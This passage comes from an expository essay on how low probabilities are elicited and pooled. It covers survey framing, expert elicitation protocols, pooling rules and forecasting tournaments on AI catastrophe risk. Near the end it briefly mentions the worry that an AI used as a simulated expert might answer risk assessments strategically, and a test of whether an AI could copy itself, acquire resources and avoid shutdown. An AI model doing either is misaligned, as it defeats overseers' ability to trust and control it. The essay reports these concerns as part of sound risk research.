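In both models, the answers for an event and for its absence still add up to 100% on average, so this simple coherence check will miss the distortion, but others will catch it. If someone judges ten separate dangers one at a time, with a belief of 0.1% in each, the answers will add up to about 27%, though those beliefs imply at most a 1% chance that any of them happens. Zhu and colleagues also allow for people imagining fewer cases when an event has two parts, because such cases take more work to judge. With five cases instead of ten, a belief of 0.05% in AI causing extinction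 through a pandemic would produce an answer of 4.9%, which is more than the 2.7% for a belief of 0.1% in AI causing extinction by any route.

Zhu and colleagues consider the pull towards the middle rational, and for the coconut they are probably right. Someone who knows only that one throw hit does better to say two-thirds than 100%. But a lottery player knows not only the results of ten imagined tickets but also that millions of people buy tickets and hardly any win, so saying 2.6% would be a mistake. Nobody knows a comparable fact about AI, so it is unclear whether a catastrophe that doesn't turn up in ten imagined futures should be treated like the coconut or like the lottery.

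### Doubt and extreme outcomes

People also move their answers towards the middle when they distrust them. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked participants how sure they were of their decisions and estimates. Less confident participants gave answers that varied less with the actual probabilities and stayed closer to an intermediate value. Making a problem more complicated had the same effect. A respondent who leans towards 0.1%, but gives that figure 90% of the weight and a default of 50% the other 10%, will answer 5.09%. The earlier forecaster who deferred to an unknown ideal gave the same answer, but thought a full analysis might really show a risk of 50%, while this respondent uses 50% only because it is in the middle of the scale.

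Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu argued in 2018 that people with little time to think should imagine extreme outcomes more often than such outcomes happen. If a decision has one chance in 1,000 of losing $1 million, someone who imagines ten typical cases will miss the loss 99% of the time and so ignore it. A better method is to make half of the imagined cases disasters and multiply the weight of each disaster by 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002. Five disasters in ten cases then give an expected loss of 5 × 0.002 × $1 million / 10, or $1,000, which is correct. But someone who forgets the weights and simply counts cases will answer 50% when asked in a survey how likely the loss is, even though imagining so many disasters can be a sensible way to make the decision.

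*Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes experiments in which mock jurors gave more weight to the claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would match. For the same reason, someone who has just read a detailed story of an AI takeover would probably state a higher p(doom) than before. The increase is an error if the reader already knew everything in the story that bears on the risk, but not if the story describes a route to disaster that the reader had never considered.

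A stated number may also differ from the belief a person acts on. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* reports that immediately after a suicide bombing, people thought the risk had gone down but behaved more cautiously. Someone who saw only their estimates would have concluded that they felt safer.

### Percentages, odds and examples

Striking evidence that wording affects estimates of extinction comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) debated such risks for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, also surveyed 912 college graduates from the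 general public, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

The researchers then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a form that listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents gave their estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million. In a population of eight billion, the two estimates for extinction correspond to 400 million and about 530 expected deaths.

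Respondents may have learned something about small probabilities from the new form, though they learned nothing about AI or pandemics. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, says that people who give a low probability often do not know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. He mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. Karger also tried an example on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to one in 70,000, and the true figure is around one in 50,000.

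But examples can also pull answers down for no good reason. When the researchers removed the lowest examples, they found that several respondents had just been choosing the lowest number listed. Karger did not know whether these people judged small probabilities poorly or just wanted to say that the risk was very low. The 1 in 15 million is also hard to defend as a considered credence, for the same reason as the safety report's one in a billion. Even a small chance that the respondent's reassuring picture of the world is wrong could easily add more than 1 in 15 million to the risk.

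The new form changed two things at once, so the survey cannot show whether the examples or the odds had more effect. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) describes three studies of risk ladders, which list dangers in order of probability, and of similar comparisons. The ladders and comparisons tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare dangers, and changed estimates of more common ones less. But people gave very different estimates depending on whether they had to answer as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", and the comparisons did not reduce that difference. So examples probably improve answers about rare events somewhat, but they don't remove the effect of the scale.

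Odds can make a number look larger to people who read it, but people who state their own estimates as odds or frequencies sometimes give lower ones. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* found that 76.5% of participants who read a rate as "1 in X" considered the increase high or very high, against 54.1% of those who read it as a percentage. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* found that participants who estimated how many slopes or days out of 100 would have an avalanche sometimes gave lower estimates on average than those who gave a percentage. Both findings may arise because 1 in 1,000 looks bigger than 0.1%, so a respondent who wants to say that a risk is tiny has to write a larger X. Adding three zeros to "1 in 1,000" is also easier than working out that one in a million is 0.0001%.

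Some response forms don't allow very small probabilities. In one of the experiments in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, participants read about drugs with a 0.1% or 0.01% chance of side effects, but could state their own risk only in whole percentages. The smallest answer above zero, 1%, was therefore ten or a hundred times the stated risk. Some health researchers use a magnifier scale, a line from 0 to 100% with the part between 0 and 1% enlarged. Respondents can mark 0.1% on it, but they may also take the extra space as a hint that their answer should fall there.

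Another problem with forms that accept any number from 0 to 100 is that too many people answer exactly 50. Fischhoff and a colleague (1999) examined this in surveys about unlikely events such as dying from breast cancer. Some respondents seemed to mean "fifty-fifty" in the sense of having no idea, and the excess disappeared when the form offered explicit options. If one person in ten answers 50% in this sense and everyone else says 1%, the mean is 5.9%, while the median stays at 1%. The 50% answers miscommunicate what these people believe, because they don't think the event is as likely as not.

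### What rounding loses

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy called it "a fair chance", which Kennedy took to mean the odds were favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses this story to introduce a test of whether vague language loses useful information.

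"The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment" (Friedman et al., 2018) uses 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. The study divided the scale from 0 to 100% into a few bands, much as official phrases for probability do, replaced each forecast with the middle of its band, and measured how much the average squared error increased.

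| Number of equal bands | Increase in error, all forecasters | Increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.9% | 40% |
| 3 | 11.8% | 236% |
| 2 | 31.4% | 562% |

A few questions greatly raised the superforecasters' averages. Their median increases were still large, at 10%, 55% and 142%, partly because their errors were small to begin with. Good forecasters can therefore make finer distinctions than "likely" and "unlikely", even about politics, where many scholars had thought numbers gave a false impression of rigour.

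Of the original forecasts, 49% were already multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five. Estimates of AI risk also tend to be round, and the probabilities for all six of Carlsmith's steps are multiples of five. Rounding makes little difference to his total, which would rise from 5.1% to 6.6% if each probability were 2.5 percentage points higher and fall to 3.9% if each were 2.5 points lower.

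Precision at the low end of the scale mattered much more for superforecasters than for forecasters as a whole. Replacing every forecast between 0 and 14% with 7% increased superforecasters' errors by 86% on average, but increased errors for forecasters as a whole by only 3.4%. On the median question, rounding reduced the whole group's error by 0.5%. Many ordinary forecasters who said 1% would apparently have done no worse by saying 7%.

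These results do not extend to the smallest probabilities. The forecasters answered in whole percentages, so someone with a credence of 0.1% had to choose between 1%, which is ten times too high, and 0%, which no evidence could revise. The questions also could not have tested such a credence, because even if all 380 had been about events with a true probability of 0.1%, there would have been a 68% chance that none of them happened. The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, so the study provides no evidence about how precise forecasts for 2100 can be.

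### Whether experts answer differently

Most of this evidence comes from students, volunteers and members of the public. When Karger spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the list of examples on experts or superforecasters. The effect on them is probably smaller, because many specialists had a settled view of the risk before anyone surveyed them and superforecasters work with probabilities regularly. In the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction through AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, so the percentage format did not keep them from using tiny numbers.

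Knowing a subject well does not guarantee skill at stating probabilities about it. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes trying to obtain several thousand probabilities from medical specialists in cancer of the oesophagus. The specialists were uncomfortable with a line marked only 0, 0.5 and 1. They then tried to picture a hundred patients with certain characteristics, but the disease is so rare in the Netherlands that this was almost impossible. Choosing between lotteries, which yields a probability without asking for a number, took too long and involved situations they found hard to imagine. AI researchers would probably struggle at least as much to picture a hundred AI catastrophes, since these doctors had treated the disease they were asked about.

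The odds form cut the public's estimate of extinction through AI by a factor of 600,000. A much weaker effect on experts would still matter, since cutting the specialists' median of 3% by a factor of only 600 would bring it to one in 20,000. To settle whether the form affects experts, an experiment could ask half of a group of them for percentages and half for odds, with and without examples.

A better format would have to be tested on questions with known answers. Karger described a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate low probabilities than others. A contributor to *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests asking first for the order of magnitude and then for a figure within it, and pointing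 out what people's answers imply so that they can correct them. For instance, someone who gives a 1% chance of extinction from any pandemic and 0.8% from a natural one has implied that 80% of the danger is natural. Karger concedes that a format that works on questions about lightning deaths might not work for AI, because lightning deaths have a base rate. He hopes to narrow the gap with intermediate questions, such as how likely a random person will be to die from lightning 50 years from now.

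In *What I Disbelieve* (2026), people rated both how probable a claim was and how strongly they disbelieved it. Disbelief rose roughly linearly as the logarithm of the probability fell, which would make the step from 1% to 0.1% feel about as large as the step from 10% to 1%. If so, people may have finer distinctions in mind than their percentages suggest. But the logarithm explained only 55% of the variation in the disbelief ratings, and an exponential curve fit almost as well.

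A researcher at Cornell University registered an experiment, *Likelihood Magnitudes and Posterior Beliefs*, to test whether people misjudge evidence more when the probabilities involved are smaller. In the earlier example of OpenAI's hacking model, likelihoods of 60% and 20% raised a 10% credence to 25%. Likelihoods of 0.6% and 0.2% should do the same, because their ratio is the same. The Bayesian sampler with ten imagined cases turns 60% and 20% into about 59% and 22%, which would raise the credence to 23.5%. But it turns 0.6% and 0.2% into 3.1% and 2.8%, which would raise the credence only to about 11%. A forecaster who worked this way would nearly ignore a rare warning sign, even one that was three times as likely if a disaster was coming than if it wasn't.

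## Structured elicitation and the pooling of expert judgements

One person's probability estimate depends on how the question is worded and which cases come to mind. Organisations that need a probability for decisions such as licensing a nuclear reactor therefore usually ask several experts. Experts who discuss the question may defer to the most senior or most confident person in the room, but without discussion they may each interpret the question differently. In statistics, elicitation is a planned procedure designed to avoid both problems, and pooling is the step that combines several people's probabilities into one.

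### Rounds and discussion

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, as described in *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), the experts all receive the same briefing, and each privately writes down a probability and the reasons for it. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of where the answers agree and what arguments the outliers gave. The experts revise their answers, and the cycle repeats until the numbers settle. Three rounds usually take three or four months. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026).

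In a Delphi group, anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one, and exchanging reasons spreads evidence that only one person had. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people who never exchanged views, and two in which they were less accurate. Those experiments used questions whose answers the researchers could check. With an unprecedented catastrophe, nobody can check whether a group is converging on the truth. People may move towards the group's view because they have learned something or because they dislike standing out, and the final numbers look the same either way.

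A pilot study from SaferAI, a research organisation in Paris, shows that agreement within one group of experts may mean little. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal gang would be to produce working malware with the help of AI systems of varying ability. They divided the experts into two groups, with the same briefing and procedure for both. By Lorenz and Fritz's calculation, the two groups' average answers differed by 16.6 percentage points, a difference that a study with only one group would have missed.

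The pilot followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out for conservation researchers. Experts first investigate the question and answer it privately. They then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. The aim of the discussion is to clear up ambiguous words and share evidence, and nobody has to agree. Everyone then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. For an unknown quantity, each expert answers four questions:

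1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The last question lets experts choose how wide a range they can defend. Psychologists have found that this reduces overconfidence, compared with demanding a range that is 90% certain to contain the truth. Organisers often stretch all the ranges to the same confidence afterwards to compare them. Suppose an expert's best guess for a risk is 0.1%, and they are 50% confident that it lies between 0.01% and 1%. Stretching the range to 80% confidence multiplies both distances from the best guess by 80/50, which gives a top of 1.54% and a bottom of −0.04%. This method works for quantities such as the number of frogs in a pond, but here it produces a negative probability. For yes-or-no events, IDEA normally drops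 the fourth question.

In the Sheffield framework, SHELF, experts agree on a single distribution instead of averaging their individual ones. They first record their own beliefs privately, for example with the roulette method, in which they place chips on the columns of a grid. After a discussion, they agree on the distribution that a "rational impartial observer" would hold after hearing everything, as O'Hagan (2023) explains in the talk *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*. Nobody has to give up a private opinion, so a sceptic and a pessimist about AI could both accept the result. But the roulette method is too coarse for rare events. With 20 chips, each represents 5%, so someone who believes in a 0.1% risk has to place one or none. And if the observer cannot tell which of two experts understands AI better, the group still has to decide how much weight to give each of them.

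### Testing the experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft in the Netherlands, proposed to settle the weights by an examination. In his classical model, the organisers mix the real questions with seed questions from the same field, whose answers they know and the experts do not. For every quantity, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the scale into four ranges, and over many questions the truth should land in them with frequencies p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If it actually lands in them with frequencies s, the mismatch is

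I(s, p) = sum over the four ranges of s_i × ln(s_i / p_i).

The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. With N seed questions, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a standard statistical curve, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. If F is its cumulative form, then

C = 1 − F(2N × I(s, p)).

An expert could get a good calibration score, C, by always giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score. If p_i is the probability the expert assigns to range i, and r_i is the share of the question's scale that the range covers, the score for that question is the sum of p_i × ln(p_i / r_i). The expert's information score is the average over all questions. An expert's weight is proportional to C times the information score.

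Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions on a scale from 0 to 100 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, each gives the same three values every time.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Values given (5%, 50%, 95%) | 20, 50, 80 | 45, 50, 55 |
| True answers in each range | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Mismatch | 0.044 | 0.751 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.76 |
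| Product | 0.187 | 0.0032 |

B's answers are nearly eight times as informative as A's, but the truth fell outside B's 90% ranges six times out of ten. A therefore gets 98.3% of the weight and B gets 1.7%. Organisers usually also set a minimum calibration score. With a minimum of 0.05, B would get no weight.

Scientists have used the model for volcanoes, food safety and sea-level rise, among other things. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested it on 33 studies, using most of the seed questions in each to set the weights and the rest to check them. The weighted pool beat a plain average in 26 of the 33 on a measure that combines calibration and information. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, since its calibration on the held-back questions was somewhat worse. The test used only seed questions because the answers to the target questions seldom become known.

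Seed questions on AI could ask how many chips a company will sell next year or what a new model will score on a test. An expert could answer these well and still have no idea whether people would keep control of a superintelligence. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) describes a study in which professional blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week, judged the frequency of different hands no better than other people did. If experience in dealing cards doesn't make people better at estimating how often hands come up, it would be optimistic to expect skill at forecasting chip sales to carry over to estimating the probability of extinction.

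The scoring also ignores how an expert divides up the last 5% of probability, because it uses only the 5%, 50% and 95% values. An expert who gives an extreme outcome 4% and another who gives it 0.001% could have identical scores on every seed question. Yet the weights can still have a large effect on the pooled estimate. Suppose A puts the risk from AI at 20% and B at 0.12%. With the weights above, the pooled figure is 19.7%, but it would be 0.45% if their opinions about AI were swapped. The estimate therefore differs by a factor of more than 40 depending on which of them did better on ten questions about other subjects. Seed questions are better at revealing poor judgement than at confirming good judgement. Someone whose 90% ranges miss six times in ten is probably overconfident about AI as well.

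### Breaking the question into steps

Experts may know a good deal about parts of a question they cannot answer as a whole. In decomposition, they estimate the steps of a scenario separately, and a model combines the answers. Carlsmith did this alone with his six steps. American regulators commissioned a well-known early example, the WASH-1400 study of nuclear reactors. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on LessWrong, one adviser wondered at the start, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The regulators rejected some of the study's findings in 1979, four years after publication. But its assumptions were written down, so critics could dispute particular numbers and later studies could replace them.

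In December 2025 Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, proposed a similar procedure for AI. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, and keep the plausible ones.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds (itself split into stages) and the damage a success does.
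3. Estimate these numbers for a world where AI gives attackers no useful help, using incident records and case studies.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that bear on each number.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if the attackers had an AI system that performed at a given level on the test.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a yearly risk.

For the third step, the researchers also tested whether the cybersecurity expert reviewing their probabilities was paying attention. They falsified three of the twelve, and the expert objected to all three.

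The fifth step links test scores to harm. The main test was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. An expert reads about one puzzle and assumes that it is the hardest an AI system can solve more than nine times in ten. The expert then estimates, for example, the probability that a gang with access to this system succeeds in making malware. Repeating this for about five puzzles of increasing difficulty produces a curve that gives a probability for any system whose score is known.

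In the pilot, the five puzzles took the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. Professional forecasters put the gang's chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts raised this to 30–35% with the AI models of the time and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle, including discussion, and only seven answered every question. The researchers excluded two experts who had misread the question. A curve of this kind also stops at the hardest puzzle, so it becomes less useful once AI systems can solve them all.

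The larger study was much more demanding. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine agreed to take part. For a single ransomware scenario, each expert had to estimate ten numbers at five levels of AI ability, which meant 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a workshop. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting value for a world without AI, apparently having ignored that value. Another gave the same answer at every level of ability.

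The simulation in the sixth step picks an expert at random, draws every number from that expert's answers, multiplies them and repeats. This avoids the flaw in Bates's survey analysis, which mixed different people's answers to different steps and so made the products too small. But it only partly deals with links between the numbers. Success should attract more attackers, so the number of attacks and the success rate probably rise together. Multiplying their separate averages then makes the total too low, as in the earlier example of steps that all depend on how hard AI is to control. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this link. One of the risk modellers explains in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that including such links would mean asking the experts for still more numbers, and also reports that experts often interpret even very narrow steps differently.

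Decomposition makes people's answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Wright and colleagues report on an experiment in which probabilities assembled from separately judged parts were no better calibrated than direct judgements of the whole. If people overestimate each part, multiplying the parts compounds the error. Wright and colleagues conclude that where experts get no feedback from outcomes, an organiser can only make sure that the answers are coherent.

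The procedure is best supported in cybercrime, because attacks happen every day and leave records. Murray and colleagues think it would also work for loss of control over AI, but they have not tested it there, and they note that the estimate for a world without AI then has no clear meaning. There is also no obvious equivalent of the number of attackers or their attempts per year. Experts can instead be asked about the disaster directly, which takes far less of their time but hides the steps that critics would want to examine. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

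### Scarce experts and artificial ones

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants thought that useful estimates require people who understand both AI and the field in which the harm would occur, and that such people are rare. The SaferAI team made a similar point about biology, which overlaps with AI less than cybersecurity does. Some participants suggested superforecasters as a partial substitute, but nobody knew whether a good generalist could judge how much a particular AI ability helps with one stage of an attack.

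Language models are the other substitute. Murray and colleagues had a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented cybersecurity experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences multiplied, so the two estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. Lorenz and Fritz reran the malware pilot with panels of simulated experts. One model, GPT-5.1, gave estimates within 5 percentage points of the first human group's on average, much closer than the second human group's were.

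A simulated panel also makes it easier to find out why an answer is odd. In one ransomware study, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment, but four of the five simulated experts started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. Reconvening nine busy professionals to answer a reworded question would be difficult.

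But a simulated panel contains less independent opinion than it appears to. Different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average before any discussion, and by only 0.5 after a round of feedback. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert asked five times than to five experts, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Their agreement with people is also weak evidence, because the models learned from what people have written.

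A further worry, which Jackson and colleagues call epistemic circularity, is that AI systems are being used to estimate the risk from AI. A sufficiently capable system might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and answer strategically, and this worry grows as the systems improve. The workshop did not conclude that people should stop using simulated experts, but it called for human oversight and validation. Validation is hard when there are no outcomes to check the estimates against.

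The participants objected to the models as well as to the experts. Because modellers choose a few scenarios from a vast number, many of the totals are effectively lower bounds. Most models also assume that their parameters are independent, though a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be linked, and one with ten has 45. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several imperfect models and comparing them, since agreement between models with different assumptions is some evidence for their results, and disagreement shows which assumptions matter.

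### Combining 0.12% and 20%

In 2023 two groups, 22 people in all, took part in a study of why informed people disagree about AI, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. Treat these as the answers of two experts whom you trust equally. The arithmetic mean is

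(0.12% + 20%) / 2 = 10.1%.

Bates used the other common rule, the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 0.0012 / 0.9988 = 0.0012 and 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The square root of their product is 0.0173, which converts to a probability of 1.7%. The choice of rule therefore changes the answer sixfold, and neither rule uses any information about AI.

The arithmetic mean of two answers is always at least half the higher one. If the sceptic said 0.0001% instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 10.1% to 10.0%, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.05%. If the sceptic said exactly 0%, as Huang did, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the other experts said. A single careless expert can therefore reduce the geometric mean to zero or keep the arithmetic mean high.

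The arithmetic mean is right if one of the two experts has the correct picture and you have no idea which. The calculation is then the same as for a single forecaster who is unsure what an ideal predictor would say. The arithmetic mean also gives consistent totals. Suppose both experts put the total risk at 20%, but one attributes 19.9% to biological weapons and 0.1% to cyberattacks, and the other reverses the two. If at most one of these can happen, the arithmetic mean gives 10% for each route and 20% in total. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.6% for each route and 3.1% in total.

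The geometric mean has a different kind of consistency, which statisticians call external Bayesianity. It gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose an incident occurs that both experts agree is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by three, so 0.12% becomes 0.36% and 20% becomes 42.9%. The geometric mean of the new odds gives 4.9%, and so does pooling first and tripling the pooled odds. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 21.6% and pooling first gives 25.1%. A defender of the arithmetic mean can explain this gap by saying that the worried expert thought the incident more likely beforehand and so should gain weight when it happens. Pooling first adds that weight automatically.

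The geometric mean also suits experts who have the same evidence and make random errors that are about as likely to double the odds as to halve them, because it cancels errors of that kind. The disagreement about AI does not seem to come from such errors. The two groups in the study had different views of how the world works, and weeks of discussion hardly brought them closer. The arithmetic mean is therefore the better rule for this pair, provided that equal weights are fair. If the worried expert got only 10% of the weight, the arithmetic mean would be 2.1%.

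Sometimes it is better not to pool expert judgements. Teaching slides from the University of Bristol (2013) distinguish between reaching a political compromise, taking a census of scientists' views and building a rational consensus from evidence. A census can report that some scientists say 0.12% and others 20%. Reporting only 10.1% would hide the disagreement and suggest a moderate opinion that neither group holds.

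Forecasters also often extremise a pooled probability, moving it further from 50%, because people may have different pieces of evidence. Suppose a patient has an even chance of having a disease, and two doctors run independent tests and each put the probability at 70%. Each test multiplied the odds by 7/3, so both together give odds of 49 to 9, or 84%. Averaging the two opinions gives 70%, which reflects only one test's worth of evidence. A common formula for extremising raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues found that such a rule beat several standard ones on forecasts by more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events.

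For the two AI experts, a power of 1.5 would turn the geometric mean of 1.7% into 0.23%. A power of 2 would give 0.03%, below even the sceptic's figure. That would make sense only if both had started from 50% and then found independent evidence against a catastrophe. For rare events, the formula can even move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose two experts both start from a 1% risk, find independent warning signs and each arrive at 10%. Each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 11, so their pooled probability should be 55%. Extremising away from 50% with a power of 2 would instead cut their 10% to 1.2%. The correction should move the pooled figure away from the experts' starting probability, but a large part of the disagreement about AI is over what that starting probability should be.

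## What panels and AI forecasters say about AI catastrophe

The tournament that produced the public's two very different estimates of extinction, 5% and 1 in 15 million, was meant to test whether informed people who disagreed about such risks could reach a common estimate through debate. Between June and October 2022, 169 people, just over half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists, forecast the dangers from nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages. The Forecasting Research Institute paid for accurate forecasts and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Because nobody could check forecasts for 2100 in time, payments for distant dates depended on how well people predicted one another's answers.

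Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, meaning fewer than 5,000 people left alive, at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%. For a global catastrophe caused by AI, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. About 88 superforecasters answered these questions, but the widely quoted 3% is the median of only about 30 AI experts.

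Those experts were also an unusual group. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that about 42% of all the tournament's experts, and 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected, though nobody tested it, that the specialists who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas and so might be readier to believe in an AI takeover.

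The choice of outcome even changed which danger ranked higher. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

Four months of debate changed neither side's forecasts much. Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesians weighing evidence, but less so if they were limited reasoners who looked for support for what they already thought. They point out that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, and made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, where they could soon be proved wrong. Some participants gave more practical explanations, and one recalled that replies in the comment threads often took more than a week, by which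 time people had forgotten the question. The two groups later proved about equally accurate on 38 short-range questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so their records give little reason to prefer either.

### Two camps for eight weeks

In April and May 2023 the institute ran another, smaller study, on AI alone, which is the source of the 0.12% and 20% in the pooling example. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists worried about AI risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and other effective altruists had suggested the specialists. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the camps shows how far apart informed people can be, not how opinion divides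 among experts in general.

A group of sceptics and a group of worried specialists estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse beginning before 2100 that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the specialists' fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the specialists 31. The sceptics had little influence on even the specialists' small change. Of the six specialists who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI had begun to receive attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

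Each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of understanding does not explain the deadlock. The organisers therefore asked participants to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change somebody's mind about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from opposite camps from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. For at least half the people in each camp, there was a question at least 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. If the less likely answer to a question of about that strength had a 20% chance, that answer might lower a worried person's probability of catastrophe from 25%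 to 6.2%, and the other answer might raise it to 29.7%.

When supporters of two rival views searched for events before 2030 that would separate their views, they found that even the best would close only about a twentieth of the gap. This supports part of the argument that probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes are non-canonical, which depends on rival frameworks fitting the early evidence equally well. But the search covered only what 22 people could think of in 2023, and a question that none of them thought of might separate the views better.

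The two camps' views were closer than their headline forecasts. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes short of extinction, such as a halving of the population or widespread misery, the median forecasts were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

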